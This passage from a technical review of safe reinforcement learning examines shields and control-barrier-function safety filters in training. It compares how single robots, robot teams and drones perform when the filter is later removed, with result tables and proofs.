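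Like Pranger and Könighofer's tool, the shield blocks actions whose risk is above a threshold. Here each action is a corridor the snake could enter at the next crossing, and its risk is the chance of a collision within the next 15 steps. An "informed" shield also gives the learner a reward of −100 for every blocked action, including those the learner did not propose.

After training, each policy played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a shield at a 1% threshold. The table shows the results for an agent whose rewards encouraged it to take risks and cut off its opponent.

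| Training | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% threshold | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% threshold | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% threshold | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four policies won about equally often. Without it, the agent trained without a shield won 43 fewer games, and the agent from ordinary shielded training won 208 fewer. The penalty of 100 for each blocked action closed less than half of the gap between these two agents. Wins are an indirect measure of safety, because a snake can also lose when its opponent finishes the apples first. But the agent trained without a shield was also better at avoiding collisions in unshielded tests at regular intervals during training.

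Könighofer and colleagues explain that with the ordinary shield, a blocked action never brings a negative reward, so the learner may take it for a safe alternative. They are less certain why the informed shields did not solve this. They suggest that the safety objective is harder to learn because the penalty applies to actions that could lead to a collision later, rather than to the move that causes the collision.

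The size of the penalty may add to the difficulty. With a 1% threshold, an action with a 2% risk of collision receives the same −100 as one that makes a collision certain. Losing subtracts 100 points, so a 2% risk of losing lowers the expected score by only about 2 points. States missing from training could also explain part of the gap, because a penalty teaches the learner to avoid a corridor but gives it no practice at escaping from one. The experiment did not measure how often the snakes entered unfamiliar positions, so it cannot separate these explanations.

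A second agent, rewarded for collecting apples and staying away from its opponent, gave a similar result. Training with the strict informed shield considerably reduced its collisions in unshielded tests, but training without a shield still did better. The reported wins include no measure of variation between training runs.

### Switching the shield off suddenly or gradually

Könighofer and colleagues tested finished policies, whereas Carr and colleagues let their agents keep learning after removing the shield. They used six grid tasks, such as reaching an exit while avoiding a faster robot, in which the agent sees only part of the state. The shield permits only actions that cannot lead to a forbidden state or a dead end.

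The agents learned with REINFORCE for 5,000 episodes. In two groups, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000 episodes. One group then lost it at once, while in the other the probability of applying it fell from 1 to 0. The table gives average violations over the six tasks. An episode could have at most one violation.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
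| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout, and in the test | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

All 1,867 violations in the sudden-removal group must have occurred in the last 4,000 episodes, a rate of 47%. Carr and colleagues argue that these agents rely too much on the shield and have to learn about unsafe actions after losing it. Gradual removal lets some of those actions through while the shield still blocks most of them, so the agent receives a few negative rewards and can adjust. The low count during learning is partly due to the shield's remaining interventions, so the five violations afterwards are better evidence that the agent had learned to avoid unsafe actions itself.

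Unlike in Snake, agents that began with a shield ended up safer than agents that never had one, even when the shield was removed suddenly. They had 4,000 episodes to adapt. The control group was also weak, because rewards in these tasks are rare and many unshielded agents hardly learned the task at all. In one maze, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield but reached the goal after about 47 steps with one. The shield therefore helped agents find the reward.

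When designers gradually remove the shield, the agent must actually violate safety constraints to learn the penalties that the shield had hidden. This hardly matters in a simulator, but on a physical robot each violation could cause a crash. Designers who want to avoid that have to provide the penalties in another way.

### The filter and the barrier reward in CBF-RL

*CBF-RL* runs a safety filter during training and adds a penalty to the reward based on the filter's barrier function, so that the robot can later operate without the filter. In the main experiment, one simulated robot with direct control of its velocity must cross a square area with obstacles to reach a goal.

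The barrier value $h$ is the gap to the nearest obstacle or wall. Let $n$ be the unit vector pointing directly away from it, and $v$ the velocity the policy proposes. Because the filter considers only this one constraint, it can calculate the nearest safe velocity with a formula instead of solving an optimization problem:

$$v^{\text{safe}} = v + \max\big(0,\; -\alpha h - n^\top v\big)\, n$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 per second, the gap is 0.2 metres, and the robot proposes to move towards the obstacle at 1 metre per second and sideways at 0.5. The filter cuts the approach speed to 0.2 metres per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The formula saves time in training, where 4,096 simulated robots run in parallel.

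The filter assumes continuous motion, but a simulator moves in steps of length $\Delta t$. *CBF-RL* proves that, if the robot stays in a bounded region and $\alpha\,\Delta t$ is at most 1, the barrier value after $k$ steps satisfies

$$h_k \ge (1-\alpha\,\Delta t)^k\, h_0 - \frac{\mu}{\alpha\,\Delta t}.$$

Here $\mu$ bounds the error from treating $h$ as linear during one step. The last term shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter, so a fine enough simulation keeps any violation small.

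The barrier reward has two parts:

$$r_{\text{cbf}} = \min\big(n^\top v + \alpha h,\; 0\big) + \Big(e^{-\lVert v - v^{\text{safe}}\rVert^2/\sigma^2} - 1\Big)$$

The first part measures how far the proposal falls short of the barrier condition, and it keeps growing as the proposal gets worse. The second part is the method's capped override penalty. In the example, the first part is −0.8 and the second, with $\sigma = 0.5$, is −0.92.

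The navigation task multiplies both parts by 100, so the robot loses 172 points for this single proposal. Progress towards the goal earns at most 20 points per step, and a robot that collides loses 1 point plus whatever it could still have earned. The barrier reward therefore provides almost all the explicit incentive to be safe. A robot that trains with the filter but without this reward experiences neither the barrier penalty nor the collisions.

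### Results with and without the filter

*CBF-RL* compares training with both the filter and the reward, with each one alone, and with neither. All four use PPO. The table gives the share of 1,000 random test environments in which the robot succeeded.

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
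| Barrier reward only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

With the filter on, the two policies trained with it look equally good. Without it, the filter-only policy loses 60 percentage points and does worse than the policy trained with neither aid. As in Snake, blocking unsafe actions without showing the agent their consequences left it less able to act alone than ordinary trial and error did.

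The reward seems to explain more of the combination's success than the filter does. In tests without a filter, training with both raised success by only 0.8 points over training with the reward alone, a difference that chance could easily produce in 1,000 environments. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with vehicles, where a good barrier reward alone made policies as safe as filtered training did. The filter still helps during training, when both filtered variants avoided violations and learned faster.

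The filter may also have helped the robot cope with disturbances. In a second set of runs, random noise was added to the robot's motion during training, with a standard deviation of 20% of the maximum speed. In testing without a filter, the robot trained with both the filter and the reward succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the robot trained with the reward alone. That gap is too large to come from the choice of test environments, but *CBF-RL* does not report how much results vary between training runs.

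These results suggest that the filter-only robot's failures in this task more likely came from hidden costs or reliance on overrides than from missing states. Adding the barrier reward raised success without the filter from 38.7% to 92.7%, even though the filter was still active during training. The reward-only robot, which could enter unsafe states during training, failed about as often as the robot from combined training. The barrier reward addresses both hidden costs and reliance on overrides, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. Counting overrides along the filter-only robot's routes, and repeating its training with a much smaller penalty, would help separate them.

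Even the combined policy was less safe without its filter. Its failure rate rose from 1.0% to 7.3%. *CBF-RL* reports success rates rather than violation counts, so it is unclear how many failures were collisions and how many were timeouts.

### A humanoid robot on stairs

*CBF-RL* also tested the combined training on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. A network sent commands to the robot's 12 lower-body joints 50 times a second. The network trained in a simulator and then ran on the real robot without further training or a filter.

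In one task, the robot had to avoid obstacles even when its velocity command would have driven it into them. The barrier function was again the distance to the nearest obstacle, which the robot located with a camera. In the other task, the robot had to climb stairs without hitting its toes on the next step. The barrier function was the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the vertical face of that step. The robot could not see the stairs and relied on sensing its own body.

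The robot deviated from its commands to steer around the obstacles, and it climbed a staircase of wooden pallets with 14-centimetre steps. It also managed concrete stairs outdoors and 30-centimetre steps indoors. With a policy trained without the barrier additions, the robot caught its feet on the high steps and stumbled.

These demonstrations show that a policy can keep useful safe behaviour on a complicated machine after the filter is removed, but they are weaker evidence about why it does. *CBF-RL* gives no failure rates for the physical tests and does not compare the combined policy with filter-only or reward-only versions on the robot. The stair training also included a modified reward for foot clearance and a penalty on foot forces, which may account for part of the improvement.

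### Why several robots are harder

The obstacles in these tests did not learn or depend on a filter of their own. For given positions of the robot and the obstacle, the formula always gives the same correction to the same proposed velocity. The robot can therefore learn from its own observations which velocities are safe.

In a team, a central filter's corrections and the override penalties also depend on what the teammates propose. A robot that cannot observe those proposals cannot exactly predict the corrections or the penalties.

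Removing the filter from a whole team, unlike removing it from one robot, also changes each robot's surroundings, because its teammates start executing their own proposals. In the corridor, the filter would no longer turn orange around to make way for blue, even though blue may have learned to rely on that.

The chance that at least one robot fails also grows with the number of robots. If five robots each failed independently at *CBF-RL*'s rate of 7.3%, at least one would fail in 32% of episodes, not counting failures caused by their interactions. In Gadipudi and colleagues' simulations, robots trained with *CBF-RL*'s filter and rewards were then run without the filter. They collided in at most 4% of episodes when alone, but in up to 67% in teams of three.

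## Removing the shield from a team of robots

Gadipudi and colleagues trained teams under a central CBF filter and then ran them without it. Their simulated robots are discs with a 15-centimetre radius in a 10-by-10-metre arena. In the training layout, the robots start on a circle, each with its goal on the opposite side, so they all head for the centre, where two or four round obstacles stand in the way. Some teams command velocities directly, and others command accelerations, which makes collisions harder to avoid. Unless stated otherwise, each result comes from 300 test episodes without a filter, 100 for each of three training runs.

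### One correction for the whole team

At every training step, the filter corrects all the proposed commands in one joint optimization. For $n$ robots and $m$ obstacles in a square arena, the number of collision constraints is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} + nm + 4n,$$

where the terms count pairs of robots, robots with obstacles, and robots with walls. With two obstacles, that makes 21 constraints for three robots and 310 for twenty. The obstacle and wall terms grow in proportion to the team, but the number of pairs grows with its square.

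The filter has to correct all pairs together, because a correction that separates two robots can push one of them into a third. In a hypothetical example, three robots stand in a row with no spare distance between them. The left robot proposes to drive right at 1 metre per second, and the other two propose to stay. A filter that corrected only the left pair would give both robots 0.5 metres per second and drive the middle robot into the right one. The joint solution gives all three robots a third of a metre per second. The left robot's proposal therefore changes the right robot's command, even though the right robot's own proposal was compatible with the middle robot's.

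Checking safety pair by pair is also not always enough. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) gives an example with three aircraft that cannot stop in the air. Any two would be safe from their starting positions if they were alone, but together the three come too close, even though all try to keep apart.

### Learning only from executed actions

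The first remedy deals with action aliasing. Gadipudi and colleagues replace the usual actor-critic learner with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an algorithm designed for learning from a fixed set of recorded data. Let $u$ be the joint command that the filter executed, $o$ all the robots' observations, and $o'$ the observations at the next step. Training repeats three updates:

1. A central critic for each robot $i$ moves its estimate $Q_i(o,u)$ towards $r_i + \gamma V_i(o')$, where $V_i$ is a second network that estimates the value of a situation.
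2. $V_i(o)$ moves towards $Q_i(o,u)$, but the loss gives a weight of 0.7 to squared errors where $Q_i$ is higher than $V_i$ and 0.3 to those where it is lower.
3. The policy learns to imitate the executed commands, with more weight on those that turned out well. The weight is proportional to $e^{3A_i}$, where the advantage $A_i$ is $Q_i(o,u) - V_i(o)$.

The second update uses uneven weights instead of searching for the best action. Suppose the data contain two commands executed equally often in the same situation, one worth 0 and the other 10. Their ordinary average is 5, but the weighted loss is smallest at 7, because $0.7 \times (10-7) = 0.3 \times (7-0)$. The estimate is therefore closer to the value of the better command, and the critic never has to evaluate a command that is missing from the data. In the third update, a command with an advantage of 0.5 counts about 4.5 times as much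 as one with no advantage. Steps on which the filter intervened have their weight multiplied by a further factor of up to six.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) instead uses the critic to evaluate fresh proposals, including unsafe ones that the filter has always corrected. Filtering each of these proposals first would require solving 8,192 joint optimization problems per environment step with this experiment's batch sizes, which would take about three seconds.

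The earlier objection to storing executed actions does not apply here, because it concerned on-policy updates and IQL only imitates the stored actions.

### Imitating the filter at states the team never visits

A policy that copies executed commands still has no data from situations the filter prevented. The second remedy supplies some, and Gadipudi and colleagues call it off-support safety-filter distillation. At each update, the program does the following:

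1. It draws 256 joint states. About 40% are synthetic, with robots placed within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, a wall or each other and heading towards it. Another 30% come from the replay buffer, and the last 30% are buffer states with random changes to positions and velocities.
2. A simple reference controller proposes a command for every robot. It steers towards the goal and turns clockwise around whatever is in the way.
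3. The training filter corrects these proposals jointly. The result is the label $y$, with one part $y_i$ for each robot.
4. The policy network, which receives only robot $i$'s own observation $o_i$, moves its output $\pi(o_i)$ towards $y_i$.

With $u_{\max}$ as the largest command, the imitation loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\lVert \pi(o_i) - y_i \rVert^2}{u_{\max}^2}\Big].$$

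No robot moves while this happens, so the team can learn about near-collisions without having any. The main alternative, an older method called DAgger, would bring the collisions back because it runs the learner's own policy and asks an expert what the learner should have done. There were no collisions in any training run with the two remedies.

When two robots are on course to collide, the joint filter shifts both commands, so the labels teach each robot to do roughly half of the avoiding. That is enough only if the other robot does its half, which is likely here because all the robots run the same network. A robot that cannot observe what its neighbour intends cannot match the labels exactly, but it does not need to. For robots that command velocities, the paper proves that no two collide if each keeps the violation of its own half of the constraint below $\tfrac12\alpha\rho_{\text{pair}}$,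 where $\rho_{\text{pair}}$ is the safety margin between robots. With $\alpha = 3$ per second and a margin of 0.2 metres, each robot may violate its half by up to 0.3 metres per second.

### Taking the method apart

The ablation uses the hardest training setting. Three robots control their acceleration among four obstacles and sense only what is within 3 metres. Gadipudi and colleagues also ran each policy, without retraining, on a team of sixteen robots with two obstacles. The table gives the share of episodes with any collision and, in brackets, the share of robots that reached their goals. A robot can still reach its goal after a collision.

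| Training | 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 16 robots, 2 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% (100%) | 100% (99.7%) |
| IQL | 8.0% (99.9%) | 100% (99.9%) |
| SAC and filter imitation | 0% (95.4%) | 13.0% (99.6%) |
| IQL and filter imitation | 0% (93.4%) | 7.0% (99.6%) |
| Filter imitation only | 0% (93.2%) | 2.0% (92.6%) |

According to the paper's appendix, SAC alone recorded the proposed action, treated the filter as part of the environment and received no override penalty. In theory, this combination hides the consequences of an unsafe proposal most completely. The 98.3% therefore doesn't establish how SAC performs in general. The experiment didn't include SAC trained on executed actions, and it included the penalized version only as the CBF-RL baseline.

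Replacing SAC with IQL removed most of the collisions among three robots. The filter was still on during training, so the IQL buffer also lacked near-collision states, and the remaining 8.0% collision rate is a rough estimate of the effect of those missing states. With sixteen robots, the same IQL policy collided in every episode. Crowding puts the robots in situations that a filtered team of three never enters, where having sound learned values for familiar actions helps little.

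Value errors and missing states are thus separate problems, but the table does not show that each causes a fixed share of the collisions. Filter imitation reduced collisions among three robots to zero even with SAC, whose values should be as misleading as before. The imitation loss has a large weight in training and seems to outweigh the critic wherever safety is at stake. Once filter imitation is in place, correcting the values therefore prevents no further collisions among three robots.

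The evidence for the missing-states explanation also has a gap. Filter imitation adds unfamiliar states, but it also trains the policy on safe commands in familiar ones. The paper does not test a version that imitates the filter only at buffer states, which would separate these two effects. The sixteen-robot result makes the unfamiliar states the more likely explanation, since IQL alone had already copied plenty of safe commands from the buffer.

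The difference between 7.0% and 13.0% is weak evidence for choosing between IQL and SAC once imitation is in place. When the researchers varied the sensing radius, the sixteen-robot collision rate was 13.0% at 1.5 metres, 12.0% at 2 metres, 15.7% at 2.5 metres, 7.0% at 3 metres and 13.0% with unlimited sensing. There is no obvious reason why 3 metres, the standard setting, would be so much better than nearby settings, so part of its advantage may be luck.

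The weight of the imitation loss had a clearer effect. Raising it from 10 to 100 (the standard was 50) cut collisions among sixteen robots from 36.0% to 1.3%, but the share of goals reached by three robots fell from 97.9% to 93.3%. With sixteen robots, imitation alone was safer than the standard combination, but fewer of them reached their goals, because the policy copies a simple controller and has no reward to improve on it.

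### Whose overrides caused the collisions

The ablation gives little evidence about what a robot learns from its teammates' overrides, because all the robots share one network, the joint filter usually corrects both robots of a conflicting pair, and the collision rate combines crashes between robots with crashes into obstacles. With four obstacles at the centre, a robot trained by SAC could fail in nearly every episode even if it had no teammates. Gadipudi and colleagues do not report a one-robot version of the ablation, which would show how much of the 98.3% remains without teammates.

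Two further tests would need no new training. The first counts the two kinds of collision separately. The second removes the filter from one robot while still correcting its teammates. If that robot is safe beside filtered teammates but collides beside unfiltered ones, it has learned to rely on the filter to correct them. Removing the filter from every robot at once cannot reveal this reliance.

### CBF-RL in a team

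The comparison with *CBF-RL* covers one and three robots, both kinds of motion, and policies that observe either the whole scene or only what is nearby. The table again shows collisions, with goals reached in brackets.

| Robots, obstacles, observation | IQL and imitation: velocity | IQL and imitation: acceleration | CBF-RL: velocity | CBF-RL: acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, full | 0.3% (99.3%) | 0% (100%) | 0.3% (99.3%) | 4.0% (97.3%) |
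| 1, 4, local | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) | 0% (99.3%) | 2.7% (99.0%) |
| 3, 2, full | 0% (100%) | 0.3% (100%) | 3.3% (94.3%) | 23.7% (100%) |
| 3, 2, local | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) | 5.7% (37.7%) | 22.7% (99.3%) |
| 3, 4, full | 7.3% (99.7%) | 8.3% (98.9%) | 20.7% (0.2%) | 67.3% (12.4%) |
| 3, 4, local | 0% (95.4%) | 0% (93.4%) | 4.7% (0%) | 44.0% (11.4%) |

With local observation, the policies that imitated the filter had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. Local sensing did better than full observation in the crowded setting because the full-observation policies cut inside the safety margin at narrow gaps between two obstacles and sometimes hit one. The local policies waited at these gaps and so missed some goals, but the filtered reference controller also missed some, reaching only 95% of them in these scenes.

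CBF-RL's collision rate rises more from one robot to three than the number of robots explains. If three robots each failed independently at the single-robot rate of 2.7%, 8% of episodes would contain a collision, but the measured rate was 44.0%. Some of the excess must come from the robots' effect on each other, in training or in the test. Robots that never reach their goals also spend longer in the arena, so they have more time to collide.

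Even with the filter on, CBF-RL's policies for three robots and four obstacles reached only 0% to 13% of their goals, so removing the filter does not explain the low share. Gadipudi and colleagues blame the barrier reward, which discourages robots from moving towards obstacles or each other, as they must to cross a crowded centre. Strictly, the penalty applies only to approaching too fast. But a robot that explores at random near an obstacle will often propose a command that is too fast, so keeping away from the centre may have been the easiest thing to learn, as with the heavily penalized robot on the number line.

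The baseline used the same SAC learner as the ablation and differs from SAC alone only in its added reward. In the ablation's setting, that reward therefore cut collisions from 98.3% to 44.0%, but it also cut goals reached from 100% to 11.4%. Xu and colleagues penalized corrections without such a loss, perhaps because their vehicles could already drive to their goals before the penalty began.

CBF-RL originally used PPO, so this experiment tests its filter and reward inside a different learning algorithm. The researchers tried only three reward weights, 0.3, 1 and 3, with one training run each. They kept 3, which gave the fewest collisions. If they had also considered goals reached, the baseline might have looked less cautious.

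Filter imitation can also fail in cluttered environments. In an audit of additional policies, one full-observation policy for three velocity-controlled robots among eight obstacles collided in 98% of episodes.

### From three robots to twenty

The policy network represents each robot or obstacle within sensing range as a short list of numbers, including the barrier value and the direction away from it. An attention layer then combines any number of these lists into a single list of fixed size. A policy trained with three robots can therefore run on a larger team without changes.

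Gadipudi and colleagues tested teams of up to twenty robots with two obstacles. There were no collisions in any episode with eight or fewer robots. When starts and goals were random, the collision rate stayed below 1% for teams of up to sixteen and reached 3.3% at twenty, and more than 99% of the robots reached their goals. In the circle layout, where every robot crosses the centre, collisions occurred only in teams of more than twelve. Most were with obstacles, which have a smaller safety margin.

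Each robot's policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per step, regardless of team size. The joint filter is faster than the policy for a team of three, at 0.3 milliseconds. It takes 16.9 milliseconds for twenty robots, which still fits within the 50-millisecond control step. These times exclude communication.

Computing time alone is a better reason to split a filter than to remove it. Xu and colleagues found that their central filter took longer than its 100-millisecond time step with 20 or more vehicles, while the split version's average time rose only from 3.3 milliseconds with 2 vehicles to 8.0 with 50. However, the split version requires every vehicle to broadcast its state and route, which the robots without a filter don't need to do.

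### From imitation loss to collision probability

In *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022) showed that a controller trained to imitate a sufficiently robust CBF controller can have a safety guarantee, though a disturbance that depends on the learning problem weakens it. Gadipudi and colleagues prove a more specific chain of bounds for teams.

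Let $\pi(x)$ be the team's joint command in state $x$, and let $e(x) = \lVert \pi(x) - y(x) \rVert$ be its distance from the filter's label. Each constraint has the form $a_c^\top u \ge b_c$, and the policy's shortfall on it is

$$\nu_c(x) = \max\big(0,\; b_c - a_c^\top \pi(x)\big).$$

1. The imitation loss determines the average error on the states drawn for imitation: $\mathbb{E}[e^2] = n\,u_{\max}^2\,L$.
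2. The error limits the shortfall: $\nu_c \le \lVert a_c \rVert\, e$, where $\lVert a_c \rVert$ is 1 for obstacles and walls and $\sqrt2$ for pairs of robots. If the label itself violates the constraint, its violation has to be added.
3. The shortfall limits how far the barrier value can fall. If $\nu_c$ never exceeds $\bar\nu$ and the team starts in the safe set, then $h_c \ge -\bar\nu/\alpha$ at every later step.
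4. A collision requires $h_c$ to fall below $-\rho_c$, where $\rho_c$ is the safety margin. At any given step, the probability of this is at most

$$\frac{C\;\mathbb{E}[\nu_c^2]}{(\alpha\rho_c)^2}.$$

Under the coverage assumption, the running team enters any region of states at most $C$ times as often as the imitation procedure samples it, where $C$ is a constant.

The third link is the most useful in practice because it means small errors do not add up over a long run. With $\alpha = 3$ per second and steps of 0.05 seconds, each step removes 15% of the effect of earlier shortfalls. If two robots approach each other 0.3 metres per second too fast, they use up at most 10 centimetres of their 20-centimetre margin, however long this continues.

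The probability bound is much weaker. The following calculation applies it to policies from the paper's audit, which were trained with five velocity-controlled robots and four obstacles. Their imitation loss was 0.012 and their top speed was 2 metres per second. The typical error is $2\sqrt{5 \times 0.012} = 0.49$ metres per second, so the typical shortfall for a pair can be as large as $\sqrt2 \times 0.49 = 0.69$. The denominator is $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. Even with $C = 1$, the bound on the collision probability is $(0.69/0.6)^2 = 1.3$, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The loss would have to be about 130 times smaller to bring the bound down to 1% per step, and an episode can last 1,000 steps.

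Measuring the shortfall directly, at about 0.05 metres per second, lowers the bound to $0.7\% \times C$ per step. The audit found that $C$ can be as high as 8 for pairs of robots, so the bound is still almost 6% at every step, although these policies collided in 0.7% of whole episodes. The theorem is correct, but it guarantees very little at the losses reached in training. The loss is more useful for comparing policies. Across 21 policies for velocity-controlled robots, its rank correlation with the collision rate was 0.86.

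Both assumptions also limit where the result applies. Coverage depends on where the robots go without the filter, so a designer can measure $C$ only by running them without it, and a value measured in one setting may not hold in a more crowded one. The probability bound requires robots that execute velocity commands exactly. For robots that command accelerations, the paper has a weaker theorem with an extra term for the length of the time step. In a simulated worst case, a robot that passed an obstacle at an angle lost 8 to 10 centimetres of its 10-centimetre clearance margin. The ablation, the twenty-robot tests and the flights all used acceleration commands, so the evidence for their safety is experimental.

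### Eighteen flights

Gadipudi and colleagues took the acceleration policies trained with three robots and ran them on Crazyflie quadrotors, without a filter or retraining. Sixteen flights had three drones and two flights had five. Motion-capture cameras supplied the positions, and a laptop calculated each drone's command from what that drone would have sensed. The drones flew at a fixed height in a smaller copy of the arena, at half the simulated pace. The obstacles were stacks of buckets, except in three flights that used virtual obstacles.

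In 17 of the 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. The centres of two drones were never closer than 18 centimetres in those flights, and their propellers would touch at 13. In the remaining flight, two drones met at an opening in the middle of a tight row of obstacles, and the policy directed them towards each other until they touched. The drones were following their commands accurately, so the fault lay with the policy. The team flew that layout only once.

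The policy also treated each bucket stack as a disc 30 centimetres in radius, although the rim measured 16. In four flights, a drone's disc entered one of these enlarged discs, which would have counted as a collision in the simulator, but the real gap to the rim never fell below 3 centimetres. One contact in 18 flights is compatible with a true rate from well below 1% to about 27%, so the flights show that the policies can work on real drones, but not how often they fail.

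### Other teams that run without a filter

After fine-tuning with a correction penalty, Xu and colleagues' vehicles rarely collided without their filter, even though the training used neither IQL nor synthetic states. The penalty may have been enough because the vehicles had first trained for 100 iterations without a filter. They were still colliding more than twice per kilometre at the end of that period, so the network had trained on near-collisions and their consequences before the filter began to prevent them. Gadipudi and colleagues' robots trained behind a filter from the first step. Starting the vehicles from an untrained network under the same filter and penalty would test this explanation.

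*GCBF+* (2024) also trains a policy to imitate a central CBF filter and then runs it on each robot separately, but the simulated robots execute their own policy during training, so there is no shield to remove. They sometimes collide, so the training data includes near-collision states. The barrier function is a neural network trained alongside the policy. After training with 8 robots and 8 obstacles, more than 98% of robots reached their goals without a collision in teams of 256 and 1,024 among 128 obstacles. Central filters with hand-written barriers were too slow to test beyond 32 robots. The 98% is a share of robots, which is a more lenient measure than the share of episodes without any collision. In a team of 1,024, about 20 robots could still crash or never arrive.

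Other methods use the filter only to shape the training reward, without correcting the robots' actions. *LEARN* (2025), which trains teams of quadrotors, describes a group of these methods. Its own reward drops the terms for saving energy and flying smoothly whenever the filter triggers, so a drone in danger loses no reward for using more energy or flying less smoothly.

In *GCBF+*, training adjusts a robot's policy together with its neighbours' so that their combined motion satisfies the barrier condition. A robot that later acts only on its own observations can therefore rely on that condition only if its neighbours follow the same policy. The half-share rule of Gadipudi and colleagues has the same requirement. Neither paper reports a test in which one robot behaves differently from the rest of the team.

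## The case for training and running with the same shield

If the shield always stays on, it does not matter in practice that a policy fails a removal test by colliding without it. *Safety Filtering While Training* defended dependence on the shield for this reason, and two later papers support the position with theorems. Oh and colleagues prove that a single agent loses nothing in the long run by learning behind the right kind of filter. Wu and colleagues prove a related result for two competing robots. Both papers recommend running the trained policy with the filter it trained under.

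### Perfect filters

Oh and colleagues require that the agent never fails, not just that it rarely fails. Their definition starts from $\Omega^*$, the largest set of safe states in which the agent can remain forever. A car one metre from a wall is outside $\Omega^*$ if it is moving too fast to stop in time, even though it has not hit anything yet. An action is safe if every state it could lead to lies in $\Omega^*$. A filter $\phi$ is perfect if it meets two conditions in every state of $\Omega^*$:

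1. It always returns a safe action.
2. It returns every safe proposal unchanged.

The definition leaves open which safe action replaces an unsafe one, so a perfect filter may project, brake or pick at random.

The filter then becomes part of the environment, as the joint shield became part of the Markov game. The theorem states that if a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in this filtered environment, the actions it executes through the filter come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that never fails. The proof compares the equations for the best values with the filter and under the safety rule alone:

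$$V(s) = \max_{a}\big[r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \max_{a\ \text{safe}}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\big]$$

Condition 1 ensures that $\phi(s,a)$ is always a safe action, and condition 2 ensures that every safe action equals $\phi(s,a)$ for some proposal $a$. As $a$ ranges over all proposals, $\phi(s,a)$ therefore ranges over exactly the safe actions, so the two maxima are equal. Each equation has only one solution because $\gamma$ is below 1.

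Suppose a state has two safe actions, worth 4 and 7, and one unsafe action. The best value is 7 whichever safe action the filter substitutes for the unsafe one. If the filter also blocked the action worth 7, the best value would fall to 4.

The theorem does not require the policy to propose safe actions. If the filter replaces the unsafe action with the one worth 7, proposing either action is optimal, so an optimal policy may need the filter at every step. That is harmless while the filter works, but it leaves no protection if the filter fails even briefly.

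### How close the experiments come to the theorem

Oh and colleagues trained a simulated two-wheel-drive car with SAC on two tasks. In Goal, the car had to reach a point without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In Circle, it had to drive fast around a circle without crossing a wall. One of their two filters used a network to estimate whether an action was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned emergency policy, and accepted the action if the car could then come to a stop.

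Over five training runs per task, the simulating filter allowed no violations. The estimating filter allowed some, but fewer than occurred with unfiltered SAC or with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations. On Goal, after 100,000 steps, both filtered versions reached about the same return as unfiltered SAC. On Circle, which ran for 150,000 steps, SAC with the simulating filter learned faster and reached a higher final return than any other method.

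The Circle result supports filtering, but the theorem does not explain it. Two perfect filters would allow the same best return, so the gap between the filtered versions must come from an imperfect filter or incomplete learning. The step counts also exclude the emergency policy, which trained for 2 million steps, at least 13 times as many as the task policies, though the same filter can serve many tasks if the dynamics and the safety rule stay the same.

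*FAITH* includes a closer test on a problem with a known optimum. A point on a line must stay within a distance of 1 from the origin, and its acceleration cannot exceed 1. The reward encourages it to move towards targets outside the permitted range.

| Controller | Return | Safe episodes, where safety was possible |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | −219.37 | 100% |
| PPO trained through the exact filter | −219.40 | 100% |
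| PPO trained through a cautious filter | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| PPO trained through a loose filter | −187.46 | 0% |
| PPO trained through *FAITH*'s learned filter | −220.64 | 100% |
| The same method, but without training through the filter | −230.45 | 97.5% |

The cautious filter caps the speed at 0.5 times the remaining distance and the loose filter at 3 times, and both ignore the acceleration limit. At a distance of 0.5 from the edge, the point can stop in time from a speed of at most 1, but the cautious filter allows only 0.25 and the loose one allows 1.5. With the exact filter, PPO came within 0.03 of the optimum, as the theorem predicts, though on a very small problem. *FAITH* reuses the theorem but states that it gives no guarantee for a learned filter.

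### A contest between two robots

In Wu and colleagues' touchdown game, two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. If the robots collide, the one that was closing in faster is at fault.

A policy's exploitability is the gap between the value of the game under perfect play and the policy's payoff against the opponent that does best against it. In a game where both sides have equal chances, that value is 0, so a policy that wins 40% of games against that opponent and loses 60% has an exploitability of 0.2.

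According to the theorem, if two policies are in equilibrium in the filtered game, the actions they execute are in equilibrium in the original game, as long as both robots are limited to safe actions. If one robot could gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game, it could make the same gain in the filtered game, because a perfect filter lets safe actions through. The two policies would then not have been in equilibrium in the filtered game.

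Wu and colleagues first used an adversarial learner to produce the filter, then trained the robots using independent PPO with the filter active. They compared the result with four other training methods, testing each with and without the same filter added after training. The table gives wins and the share of episodes without a violation. In the attack-and-defence version, one robot attacks a line and the other defends it.

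| Training | Equal roles: wins | Safe | Attack and defence: wins | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in training and in use | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| The same, filter added later | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
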